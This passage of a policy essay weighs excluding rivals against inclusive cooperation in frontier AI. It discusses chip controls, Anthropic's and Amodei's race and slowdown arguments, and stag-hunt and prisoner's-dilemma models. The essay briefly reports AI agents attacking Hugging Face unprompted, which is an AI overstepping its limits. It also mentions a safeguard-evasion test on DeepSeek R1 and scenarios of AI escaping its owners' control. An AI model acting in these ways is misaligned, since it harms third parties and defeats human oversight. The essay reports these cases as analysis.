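# Excluding Rivals or Including Everyone: Which Brings More Global Benefit from Frontier Technology

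## What exclusion, inclusion and global benefit mean

A state that leads in a strategic technology, such as spaceflight, nuclear power or artificial intelligence (AI), has to decide how to deal with the states behind it, especially its main rival. It can keep the rival out, open the work to every country, or admit others on certain conditions. The choice affects how much good the technology does, which countries benefit, and whether any dangers are under control when the technology arrives.

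The United States has both included and excluded rivals in space. In October 1993, according to the European Space Agency's *Joint statement on potential Russian involvement in the Space Station* (1993), it proposed that its partners invite Russia into the space station they were designing together. Russia joined that December, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Russia Joins Space Station Project; U.S. Shuttle to Include Cosmonaut*. In 2011 Congress barred NASA from working bilaterally with China. The ban is known as the Wolf Amendment, after the congressman Frank Wolf, and experts were still arguing over it almost fifteen years later at an event that the space news site Payload covered in *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment*.

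The two decisions are hard to compare directly, because Russia in 1993 was a former enemy whose space programme had run short of money, while China in 2011 was a rising power whose programme was growing. Still, they illustrate the question that now arises with AI, whether the world gains more when the leader excludes a rival or when it includes everyone.

### Who gets in

In *bilateral exclusion*, one state bars a named rival from its technology or joint work but stays open to other states. The Wolf Amendment is a nearly pure example. Caltech's *Wolf Amendment For NASA Funding and Work With JPL*, a guide for staff at the university and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, shows how precisely a government can target such a ban. A researcher there may write a paper with Chinese colleagues only if at least one co-author works at an institution in a third country. It depends on affiliation rather than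 nationality, so a Chinese citizen may work on a NASA project, but an American with a post at a Chinese state institution falls under the ban. American export controls on AI chips, which forbid the sale of listed goods to listed buyers or require a licence for it, target China in much the same way, though they also bind sellers and data centres in other countries.

*Inclusive multilateral cooperation* means joint work, rules or access open to all states, including rivals. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a strong form, an international AI project under a treaty. The United States and China could champion it with a first coalition of supporters, but the founders would have to commit early and credibly to letting every other nation take part. Inclusion can also be much weaker. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) reports on an analysis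 of 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the United Nations and the African Union, which found that the bodies are converging on similar priorities, such as data protection and accountability for automated decisions. These priorities show what governments want from AI rules, but they don't give anyone access to models or chips, and such agreement is a weak guide to what states will do.

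A *conditional club* shares technology or control with states that accept set conditions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for one arrangement of this kind, an American-led partnership of allied states and companies to develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time). Such a group is really a club only if a rival could qualify by changing its conduct, because the conditions then give the rival a reason to change. If only existing friends can join, the group is bilateral exclusion with more participants.

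The space station partnership of 1993 fits the club better than the open model because Russia joined on terms, so it is not proof that openness works. The White House's *Joint Statement of the Space Station Partnership* held the enlarged partnership to an agreement that the original partners had signed in 1988. Russia had also promised in September not to sell missile technology to developing countries for military uses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Build Space Station*.

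A deal between the two strongest powers fits none of these definitions neatly, because the two would cooperate with each other but exclude every other country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty to stop progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of the council that governs the agreement. Other states with power or leverage over AI might join the council later. The argument for a small council is that fewer parties can respond faster, which helps in an emergency. But countries outside the council would live under rules they had little say in.

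In November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen during the summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said afterwards that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both his account and a vaguer one from China's state news agency, which mentioned only working together to keep AI under human control. Although Trump accepted an understanding with Xi, he rejected any global regulation of AI in a speech at the same summit, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports.

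### What a state can share or withhold

Inclusion depends on what a state shares as well as whom it shares it with. A state can grant *membership* in a project, with a part of the work and some say in decisions. It can pass on the *know-how to build* the technology, including designs, methods and the necessary equipment. It can give *access to the product*, as when a country buys satellite data or pays to use an AI model without learning how to make one. It can also share *information about dangers*, such as accident reports, test methods and warnings. Passing on know-how or equipment is technology sharing, while passing on only products, services or income is benefit sharing, which leaves the receiver dependent on the giver.

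Openness on one of these is weak evidence of openness on the others. The Wolf Amendment rules out a two-country project between the US and China, but Chinese institutions can still use NASA's public data and publications, according to Caltech's guidance to its staff. China also let NASA-funded scientists apply for its lunar samples, and Verdict reported that NASA's head, Bill Nelson, said he had so far seen no breach of the law.

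American policy toward China on AI in late 2026 runs across all four:

- On membership, there is no joint project and no sign of one. The experts who spoke to the broadcaster VOA for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the two governments even to discuss technological cooperation.
- On know-how, Washington restricts sales of the advanced chips that developers use to train frontier systems.
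- On the product, it has begun to restrict services as well as goods. A rule of 16 November 2026, which National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes, extends the chip controls to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.
- On dangers, the door is partly open. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expects the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and refers to a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. After the Shenzhen meeting the same newspaper was more cautious. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the governments have agreed in principle to explore such a mechanism, and its scope and operation remain unclear.

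The four overlap, and much of the practical argument is about the overlaps. Rented computing power is a service, but developers can use it to train models, so it belongs with know-how as much as with product. Access to a finished model can also help someone build another, because a user who collects enough of its answers can train a smaller model on them, a technique called distillation. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has accused several Chinese companies of using distillation to narrow the gap with American systems. *Two Visions of Global Governance in the Age of AI* (Zhang, 2026) recounts the dispute and adds that American firms distil models too. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) points out that developers who restrict access to prevent imitation may also block uses of great social value.

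Even a warning can reveal information that others could misuse. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists what a state might fear from joint safety research: that it will advance the rival's strategic capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give a hostile participant a chance to do harm. For example, a notice that an AI agent has broken into a hospital's network could also serve as instructions for an attack if it explains exactly how the agent got in.

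Membership does not necessarily bring know-how. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis want every state to be able to join their consortium, but they concede that it may have to be selective about which experts it accepts, for fear of misuse, and they want safeguards around sensitive research. A small country might therefore have a vote and a share of the proceeds but learn nothing about how to build the system.

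### What counts as global benefit

*Global benefit* has three parts: size, spread and shared harm avoided. Size is the total gain from the technology, such as diseases cured, data gathered and work done more cheaply. Spread is how widely countries and people share that gain. Shared harm is damage that would cross borders no matter who built the technology, such as fallout from a reactor or an AI-driven cyberattack that spreads by accident.

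An approach can do well on one part of global benefit and badly on another. If it held, the draft treaty against superintelligence would do very well on shared harm avoided but badly on size, because the world would forgo whatever good the more advanced systems might have brought. There is no agreed way to weigh the two against each other, so a single score for "global benefit" would hide a judgement about how much risk a given gain is worth.

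Spread raises a different difficulty, since the countries it is meant to reach may not want what the great powers are offering. Zhang, a researcher at the Institute for China-America Studies, contrasts an American approach of trusted networks and selective participation with a Chinese one that stresses development and broad participation. He observes that most developing economies care less about joining a technological bloc than about affordable AI tools, infrastructure and investment. If he is right, access to the product may do more for spread than membership in the project. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* applies a similar idea in proposing a Frontier AI Collaborative, a body that would use pooled money from member states to acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to people whom the market serves badly.

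Being ahead is not among the three parts, although it dominates the political debate. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), the dominant view in American politics is that the United States should preserve a general technological advantage over China. But one country's lead is the other's lag, so the two cancel out in a sum for the whole world. A lead adds to global benefit only through its effects, for instance if the leading state uses it to work on safety, or if its rival would have used first place to start a war. Those may be good arguments, but they have to be made separately from the case for national advantage.

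Any claim about benefit also needs a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened under a different policy. Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, criticizes the US chip controls of October 2022 in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*. He complains that the government carried out no cost-benefit analysis for the controls and that officials still cannot say clearly what they have slowed. Critics like him face the same difficulty, because nobody can observe how China would have developed without the controls.

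### Races, leaders and laggards

*Race dynamics* are the pressure on rivals to move faster and take more risk because each fears that the other will finish first. Suppose two laboratories in rival countries are working toward the same powerful system, and the *leader* is three months ahead of the *laggard*. Thorough safety tests take four months. If the leader runs the tests and the laggard skips them, the laggard wins by a month. The laggard can win only by skipping them. So both skip the tests, and the resulting system is more dangerous than either country wanted.

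The numbers are only illustrative, but changing them shows what the result depends on. With a one-year lead, the leader could finish its tests and still come first. If second place were worth almost as much as first, neither side would have much reason to cut corners. A government that excludes its rival usually hopes to lengthen the lead, while one that shares hopes to make first place matter less. But exclusion may frighten the laggard into rushing, and sharing may let it catch up with the leader.

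AI has both features that make for a bad race. *The Manhattan Trap* reports that advocates of racing expect superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, which makes coming first enormously valuable. The gap between rivals also looks small. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, judges that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

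Which country leads depends partly on the measure. Turbov observes that Washington judges leadership in AI by computing scale, market value and the test scores of its best models, while Beijing looks at how deeply the technology has entered public services and industry. A country that is behind overall can also be ahead in something the leader needs. For example, the partners who invited Russia to join the space station cited its extensive experience in human space flight.

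Most of the technologies in dispute are *dual-use*, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. A rocket can carry a weather satellite or a warhead, and a chip that helps to design drugs can also help to pick targets. A state that shares a technology for peaceful purposes can therefore seldom be sure that its use will stay peaceful. American officials defend the chip controls by pointing to "military-civil fusion", a Chinese policy under which the armed forces draw on civilian advances. Triolo answers that every country's armed forces do the same, and that the vast majority of AI applications in China are civilian. Both claims can be true, but they don't establish how much military strength a given shipment of chips would add.

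Supporters of exclusion, openness and clubs disagree partly about values, such as how to weigh a wide spread of benefits against a lower risk of disaster, but a good deal of their disagreement is about facts. Does admitting a rival change how it behaves, outside the project as well as inside it? Does shutting a rival out hold it back, and for how long, or does it push the rival to build its own technology? When does handing over technology end a race, and when does it only narrow the gap between competitors? Can openness, help with safety or a mutual slowdown calm a race, or do states take bigger risks once a technology seems safer? Who gets the benefits under each approach?

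## The case for keeping a rival out

Until 2022 the United States aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies. Jake Sullivan called that policy a "sliding scale" and dropped it in a speech on 16 September (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). For foundational technologies such as advanced chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". The chip controls followed three weeks later, in October.

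Under a sliding scale, a country that makes tenth-generation chips can sell a rival the eighth generation, and when it reaches the twelfth it can sell the tenth. The rival stays two generations behind but keeps improving. Sullivan's doctrine aims to hold the rival where it is while the leader advances. He justified this by calling computing a "force multiplier" for other technologies. He also thought that controls could gradually weaken an adversary, and said that the restrictions on Russia that year had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. Russia's experience is a weak guide to China's, though, because Russia had a much smaller chip industry of its own.

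The same speech promised closer technological ties with allies, including India, South Korea and Japan, so the doctrine is to exclude one rival rather than to keep technology secret from everyone. Its supporters think a lead keeps weapons from the rival and also gives the leader time to make the technology safe, strengthens its position in negotiations, and lets it spread the benefits on its own terms.

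### What the rival's armed forces would gain

Sullivan later set out the military reasoning in *Foreign Affairs*, writing that civilian breakthroughs in China flow directly into national security because so little separates civilian from military work there. Dean Cheng, a longtime analyst of the Chinese armed forces, similarly argues that the People's Liberation Army is involved in so much of China's space programme that NASA could hardly work with the civilian part alone.

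Anthropic's *2028* (2026) applies the argument to AI. Anthropic has a commercial interest, since Chinese models compete with its own, but its paper is among the fullest statements of the case. According to the company, the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of uncrewed vehicles. Software also reaches the field faster than most weapons, and Anthropic expects that a government could put a new ability, such as autonomous targeting, into use within weeks. The company also fears that AI could make repression easier, because dictatorships have always needed many people to watch and punish the rest, and AI could do much of that work.

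In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) replies that advocates assert the danger of a Chinese lead more than they demonstrate it. He asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how large it would be, how long it would last, and why a slightly better model should outweigh manufacturing, energy, minerals and logistics.

The advocates' best answer concerns cyberattacks. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into an attack without human help. By Anthropic's account, Firefox's developers then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, its government could have used the flaws before anyone fixed them. A few months matter a great deal here because a flaw is useful to an attacker only until it is fixed. The same few months might matter much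 less in a conventional war, for the reasons Bauschard gives.

### Time to make the technology safe

In the example of the two laboratories, a leader with a year's lead could finish its safety tests and still come first. Anthropic wants the United States to lead China by 12 to 24 months, and thinks the country could do so by stopping chip smuggling, cutting off Chinese access to foreign data centres and curbing distillation. It warns that if the gap is small, companies will release models with less testing and governments will hesitate to regulate them.

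Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers are less careful. As of 2025, only three of thirteen leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested a version of DeepSeek's R1 model with a common technique for getting round safeguards. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. These figures are a reason not to want less careful developers in the lead, but they don't show that a longer lead would make American companies more careful.

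In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues for keeping a lead over rivals but also calls on American companies to slow down. He gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has begun to help build its own successors, which could make progress too fast for anyone to control. The second is that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

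Amodei's plan has three steps: independent evaluators inside every frontier company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The first two steps leave China free to carry on. Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down* that Amodei acknowledges democracies can therefore slow down only as far as their lead allows. Each month of delay shortens that lead by a month unless China slows down too. So Amodei also asks Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

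The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes an unresolved tension between asking the United States to slow down and asking it to widen its lead. The two aims are compatible if the controls slow China more than the United States slows itself. A calculation in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests how the United States could at least keep its lead.

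Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months based on past trends. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation. If American companies delayed releasing their new models by another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to copy them, and the gap might hardly change.

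But holding back a finished model does not slow the work inside the company. Limits on computing power, or on the use of AI in AI research, would slow it, but ChinaTalk expects them to shrink the lead substantially, though probably not eliminate it. Holding back finished models therefore protects the lead best but does less about the danger that worries Amodei, AI that improves itself faster than people can follow.

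In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) bases his argument on computing power, in which he estimates the US has an advantage of about nine to one. As AI improves, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers, and more AI workers in its economy or armed forces, so a brief slowdown need not set it back much. The US advantage depends on export controls. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the Senate, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap.

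Sources disagree about how long the lead can last. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main competitor to the American chip designer Nvidia, will produce only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Yet NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that China has continuously narrowed the gap in AI despite the restrictions. Anthropic blames smuggling, rented chips and distillation. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic gives is thus a forecast of what tighter controls would achieve, and it is well above the roughly seven months that Epoch measures.

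### Bargaining from in front

Many advocates of exclusion want an agreement with China eventually. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose extending the American lead partly because it would strengthen the United States in international negotiations. Their full report for the Institute for Progress also recommends using the official dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare verification methods.

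One argument for keeping a rival out is that a rival far behind has little hope of winning the race, so it gives up less by accepting limits. The leader also has more to trade, such as chips or access to its models. At present China has reason to hold out because, in Chris McGuire's judgment, it is close enough to believe it can catch up. Amodei would seek agreement in four increasingly difficult stages, which The New Indian Express describes as running from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

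The leverage from a large lead might make China more willing to sign a deal, but the lead might also make the United States less willing, because a country that is far ahead has less need of one. Kumari reports that Donald Trump, opposing calls to slow down, stressed that the United States was ahead of China and had to stay there.

China also has leverage. NDTV cites China's control of rare earths, which go into precision-guided missiles and drones, and the Chinese components in American data centres. Beijing agreed in 2025 to keep rare earths flowing in return for lower tariffs, and Washington has since had to weigh each new restriction against that truce.

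Modest cooperation also hasn't required a commanding lead. In November 2026, when most estimates put the gap at well under a year, the two governments agreed in principle to explore a channel for AI incidents. But this is weak evidence about a treaty to limit AI development, which would require far more of both sides and is where advocates think leverage matters most.

### A coalition of democracies

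Amodei set out an early version of the whole strategy in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called it an "entente", a term he took from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer other countries the benefits of AI in return for their support. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off giving up the contest and accepting the same bargain.

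The plan would not necessarily exclude adversaries permanently, because it offers them a way to join. But they would have to stop competing with the democracies, which is a far more demanding condition than accepting safety inspections or a limit on certain weapons.

By 2026 Amodei wanted the coalition to be careful as well as fast. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* describes an essay from that January in which he wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In September he asked them to slow down. His plan still included the coalition and the chip controls, but the lead was now meant to give democracies time to be careful.

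Anthropic expects that a commanding lead in AI would make the United States and its allies more attractive partners. That would enlarge both the market for American AI and the group of countries that sets the rules, and the larger group would reinforce the lead. The company wants Washington to promote exports of American chips and models so that countries come to depend on them instead of Chinese ones, an approach that shares the benefits of the technology but not the technology itself.

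Some critics object to the coalition itself. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if frontier AI is as dangerous as Amodei believes, its governance must extend beyond a single coalition. It calls for the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks to have a central role in setting testing standards. A writer in Current Affairs calls dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies shockingly simplistic, and accuses Amodei of handing a terrible power to the world's most lethal military. Amodei does recognize that danger, since The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* finds that in a June 2026 essay he presents the state as both a legitimate protector and a possible instrument of tyranny.

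In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security, regardless of its ethics. His main worry is control, because a coalition gains nothing by winning the race to an AI it cannot control. Bauschard likewise asks why the United States should expect to stay in charge of a system powerful enough to overwhelm every other source of strength. Amodei would answer that the lead is meant to give the leader time to solve that problem, so his argument depends heavily on whether the leader would use the time that way.

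### Would the leader spend its lead on caution?

Excluding China does not relieve the pressure on American companies to hurry, because they also race each other. Profile.ru's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* notes that a few months at most usually separate the leading American developers. A company with a competitor two months behind it in California still has reason to hurry, even if its Chinese competitor is a year behind. Amodei's second step, coordination among companies in democratic countries, is therefore essential to his argument, and he wants a waiver of antitrust law so that they may agree on limits.

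A leading company will sometimes give up speed for safety, as one now has. Profile.ru reports that in late November 2026 Anthropic delayed preparation of its next model by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 additional specialists to safety work. Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale work would continue and make up for part of the delay. Six weeks is also far less than the year or two that he thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

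The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a way to make companies keep to such promises. They would have to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety, and auditors inside the companies would check that they did. Since auditors may struggle to tell safety research from work that makes a model more capable, the companies would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from that share, so they would gain little by using it to seek a secret advantage. But the government would have to impose such a rule, and Trump has rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

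### Does exclusion make the rival hurry?

Beijing reacted angrily to Amodei's essay. TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu* quotes a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, who said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, grants that the case for export controls may be sound but doubts that China will negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". He thinks Amodei is giving up political room to gain material leverage. The New Indian Express adds that in one formal model of a race, the laggard stops sprinting when its fear of a catastrophe grows, not when it has fewer chips.

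Anthropic replies that China was already rushing to become self-sufficient in chips. Its big state programmes, among them Made in China 2025 and a national investment fund, began years before the controls. The company also cites an executive at a Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow this drive. If so, Washington could not slow it by selling China chips. China's avoidance of Nvidia's H200 chips, which Trump has been willing to sell, is consistent with that view, but also with the opposite view that years of restrictions have taught Beijing not to rely on American suppliers.

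A rival that foresees a permanent and overwhelming disadvantage might do something worse than hurry, such as attack before the gap grows too wide. Sullivan believes diplomacy can contain this danger. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said the Biden administration's approach was to "compete like hell" while managing the competition closely enough to prevent conflict, and he thinks this approach could survive even very powerful AI. The controls did not lead to war in those years, but China was then close behind and had reason for hope, and it has not yet faced the kind of lead the doctrine is meant to produce.

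### Can anyone hold the leader to its promise to share?

Under this strategy, most of the world has to trust the coalition to spread the benefits once it is safely ahead, because no court could compel it to. A government that intends to share could also lose an election to a party that does not.

Advocates can answer that the leader will share out of self-interest. It wants customers and allies, and it can start selling them AI services now, before the race ends. This incentive exists at the moment. According to NDTV, when Huawei bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, the US government rushed to make a counteroffer. Egypt gained from having two suppliers to choose between.

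In the future Anthropic hopes for, Chinese companies would no longer compete for customers outside a small group of autocracies. American companies would still compete with one another on price, but their government would have less need to court countries like Egypt. Those countries would depend more on American goodwill the more completely Chinese companies were excluded.

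## The case for including every country

Under the coalition strategy, Egypt could accept or reject what the winners offered but would have no say in the rules. António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, objects to that kind of arrangement. He told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

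People who favor including every country have different reasons. Some philosophers fear that a race would be a disaster even for the country that wins it. China's government wants developing countries to have access to the technology. The United Nations stresses that every state should take part in decisions that affect it. These aims can conflict. A treaty that stopped the development of more powerful AI would please the philosophers but disappoint a government that hoped to use it.

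### Could a country win the race and still lose?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is against a country's own interests. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI at least as capable as the most competent people in every kind of mental work. They begin by accepting the view of racing's supporters that AGI may come soon and could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate every other country.

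Even then, they describe five ways the winner could suffer a catastrophe. Its own AI could turn against it, or a small group could seize the AI and misuse it. A rival that feared domination could start a preventive war. Rapid change could overwhelm one institution after another, or people could hand over so many decisions to AI that they gradually lost control. Better alignment directly addresses only the first of these dangers. Preventing the others also requires laws, treaties and public debate, and a race leaves little time for them.

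A race also weakens AI safety research. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Finding that a model is dangerous also does little good if the government is too afraid of falling behind to stop development.

The paper sums up its argument in a series of payoff tables for two countries in the same position. Only the order of the scores matters, not their exact size. These are the scores for either country:

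| Outcome | Usual view of the race | Racing is more dangerous | Winning is worth less | Cooperation adds gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The race is usually seen as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. If its rival holds back, a country gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

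Taking the dangers seriously lowers the score for mutual racing from 2 to 1. But racing is still each country's better choice whatever its rival does, so both still race and end up worse off.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that coming first would bring dominance. AI may improve in small steps, so a slight lead may not be worth much. Spies could steal the leading model, and a desperate rival could sabotage or bomb the data centres. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. At these scores, though, racing never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the rival races, so a cautious government would still choose it.

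The last change raises the score for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 through joint safety research, common rules and methods of checking compliance. Deterrence, which here means threatening to disable a rival's project, also contributes to the increase, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether states should use it. The higher score is what alters the game, because a country now does best to make the same choice as its rival, whether that is to hold back or to race.

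Their conclusion therefore depends on leaders preferring mutual restraint to being the only one to race. A leader who expects AGI to bring world domination, and wants it, may prefer to race alone. But a leader who considers human extinction much worse than defeat might hold back even if a rival races, a possibility the paper raises but sets aside.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also stress that a country can influence its rival's choice, since racing convinces the rival that it must race too. In 2025 they believed that no race to AGI had begun, partly because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems. Trump's opposition to a slowdown makes that less certain now.

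### Stags and rabbits

The last column of scores describes a *stag hunt*, a game that takes its name from a parable by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, or each can catch a rabbit alone. If one waits for the stag while the other chases a rabbit, the one who waited goes home with nothing. Suppose that each hunter's share of the stag is worth three rabbits:

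| | The other hunts the stag | The other hunts a rabbit |
|---|---|---|
| You hunt the stag | 3 each | 0 for you, 1 for the other |
| You hunt a rabbit | 1 for you, 0 for the other | 1 each |

In a prisoner's dilemma, you can gain by cheating even when you know the other player will cooperate. In a stag hunt, you do best to cooperate if the other player does, so the obstacle is doubt about what they will do. Suppose you could catch one rabbit alone, and your share of a stag is worth three rabbits. You should then hunt the stag if you think the chance that the other hunter will too is more than one in three. If your share were worth only a rabbit and a quarter, you would have to be more than 80% sure. Countries in a stag hunt may therefore need only good information about each other, while those in a prisoner's dilemma also need some way to punish cheating.

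Babic and Wong (2026) argue in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* that AI is more like a stag hunt. Players in a race compete for something only one of them can have, but one country can use an AI model without leaving less for another, and anyone can run the models that DeepSeek has released. They see the "stag", the reward for cooperating, as partly the commercial gain from AI and partly the avoidance of dangerous mistakes, such as an escalation that begins because one side overestimates the threat from the other.

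This argument is convincing for a model that reads X-rays. It is less convincing for military superiority, which two rivals cannot both have and which is a large part of the American case for exclusion. The game the two countries are in depends on how much their leaders care about each.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) try to work out when each kind of game applies. The colleagues include Dung and two members of the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until developers can make it safe. In their model, which has not been peer-reviewed, two states each either pause or race, and racing carries an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe.

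If both states consider uncontrolled AI bad enough, they pause development without having to trust each other. If they fear it much less than losing the race, they keep racing. In between, the game may be a stag hunt, in which each state prefers to pause only if the other does, or the leader may pause while the laggard tries to overtake it. Racing is most tempting when the two are almost level, which is discouraging if Chinese models trail American ones by only about seven months.

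One of the model's results supports the case for inclusion. A pause becomes easier to sustain as the winner's advantage shrinks, and a credible promise to share the gains with the loser would shrink it. Roussel and colleagues concede that there currently appears to be limited room for a pause, but they expect more as people become more afraid of losing control. They cite polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence before it is demonstrably safe, though American opinion is a poor guide to what Beijing will do.

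### Why not just Washington and Beijing?

All of these games have only two players. They give the United States a reason to include China, but a deal between the two governments alone would achieve that. The draft treaty on superintelligence comes close to such a deal.

Turbov objects that this way of thinking leaves out most of the world. He expects agreements between particular governments to collapse when relations worsen. He thinks the shared priorities he found across international bodies should last longer, because each body arrived at them by facing similar problems.

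A better reason to include more countries is that more of them will be able to build dangerous systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms and hardware to eventually let developers pass today's frontier without giant data centres. A treaty between two countries would then leave out many others that could do what it forbids. Turbov writes that non-state groups can already mount cyberattacks with modest equipment. If such a group operated from a country outside the treaty, the treaty would not oblige that country's police to help.

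Roussel and colleagues consider it reasonable to model only two states because so much of the computing power and talent is, for now, in the United States and China. A deal between those two countries would cover most frontier development, and they could reach it much sooner than nearly 200 governments could agree on a treaty. But the deal would cover less as other countries caught up, so it makes more sense as a first step if other countries can join later.

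Countries may also resist rules they had no part in writing. Turbov reports that in 2022 the African Union called for Africans to set out their own ethics, policies and strategies for AI, and that by 2024 it wanted global governance to reflect the views of the Global South. A government that shared this view might sign a great-power treaty under pressure and then do little to enforce it.

Turbov's essay also contains a counterexample. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had a set of non-binding AI principles in 2019. By 2024 the G20, which includes China, India and Brazil, had endorsed them as a baseline. So a small group's rules can gain wider acceptance later, at least when they are voluntary and require little sacrifice.

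Including more countries should also save work. A method for making models refuse to help with biological weapons takes a lot of work to discover but much less to copy, so countries waste effort if each develops its own. In a race, developers keep their findings secret, so rivals have to repeat the research.

Exclusion can also duplicate whole industries. Nvidia said in its annual report that being shut out of China had helped competitors build larger ecosystems of customers and developers, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). Nvidia has an interest in making that argument because it wants to sell chips in China.

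Yet a country may want its own system even when others include it. ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, cooperates on AI with the United States, China and India. Turbov explains that ASEAN is still developing its own cybersecurity capability because depending on one power's AI would give that power leverage over ASEAN's members. Duplication also gives buyers like Egypt a choice, so it isn't all waste.

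### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its headquarters there. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the signatories.

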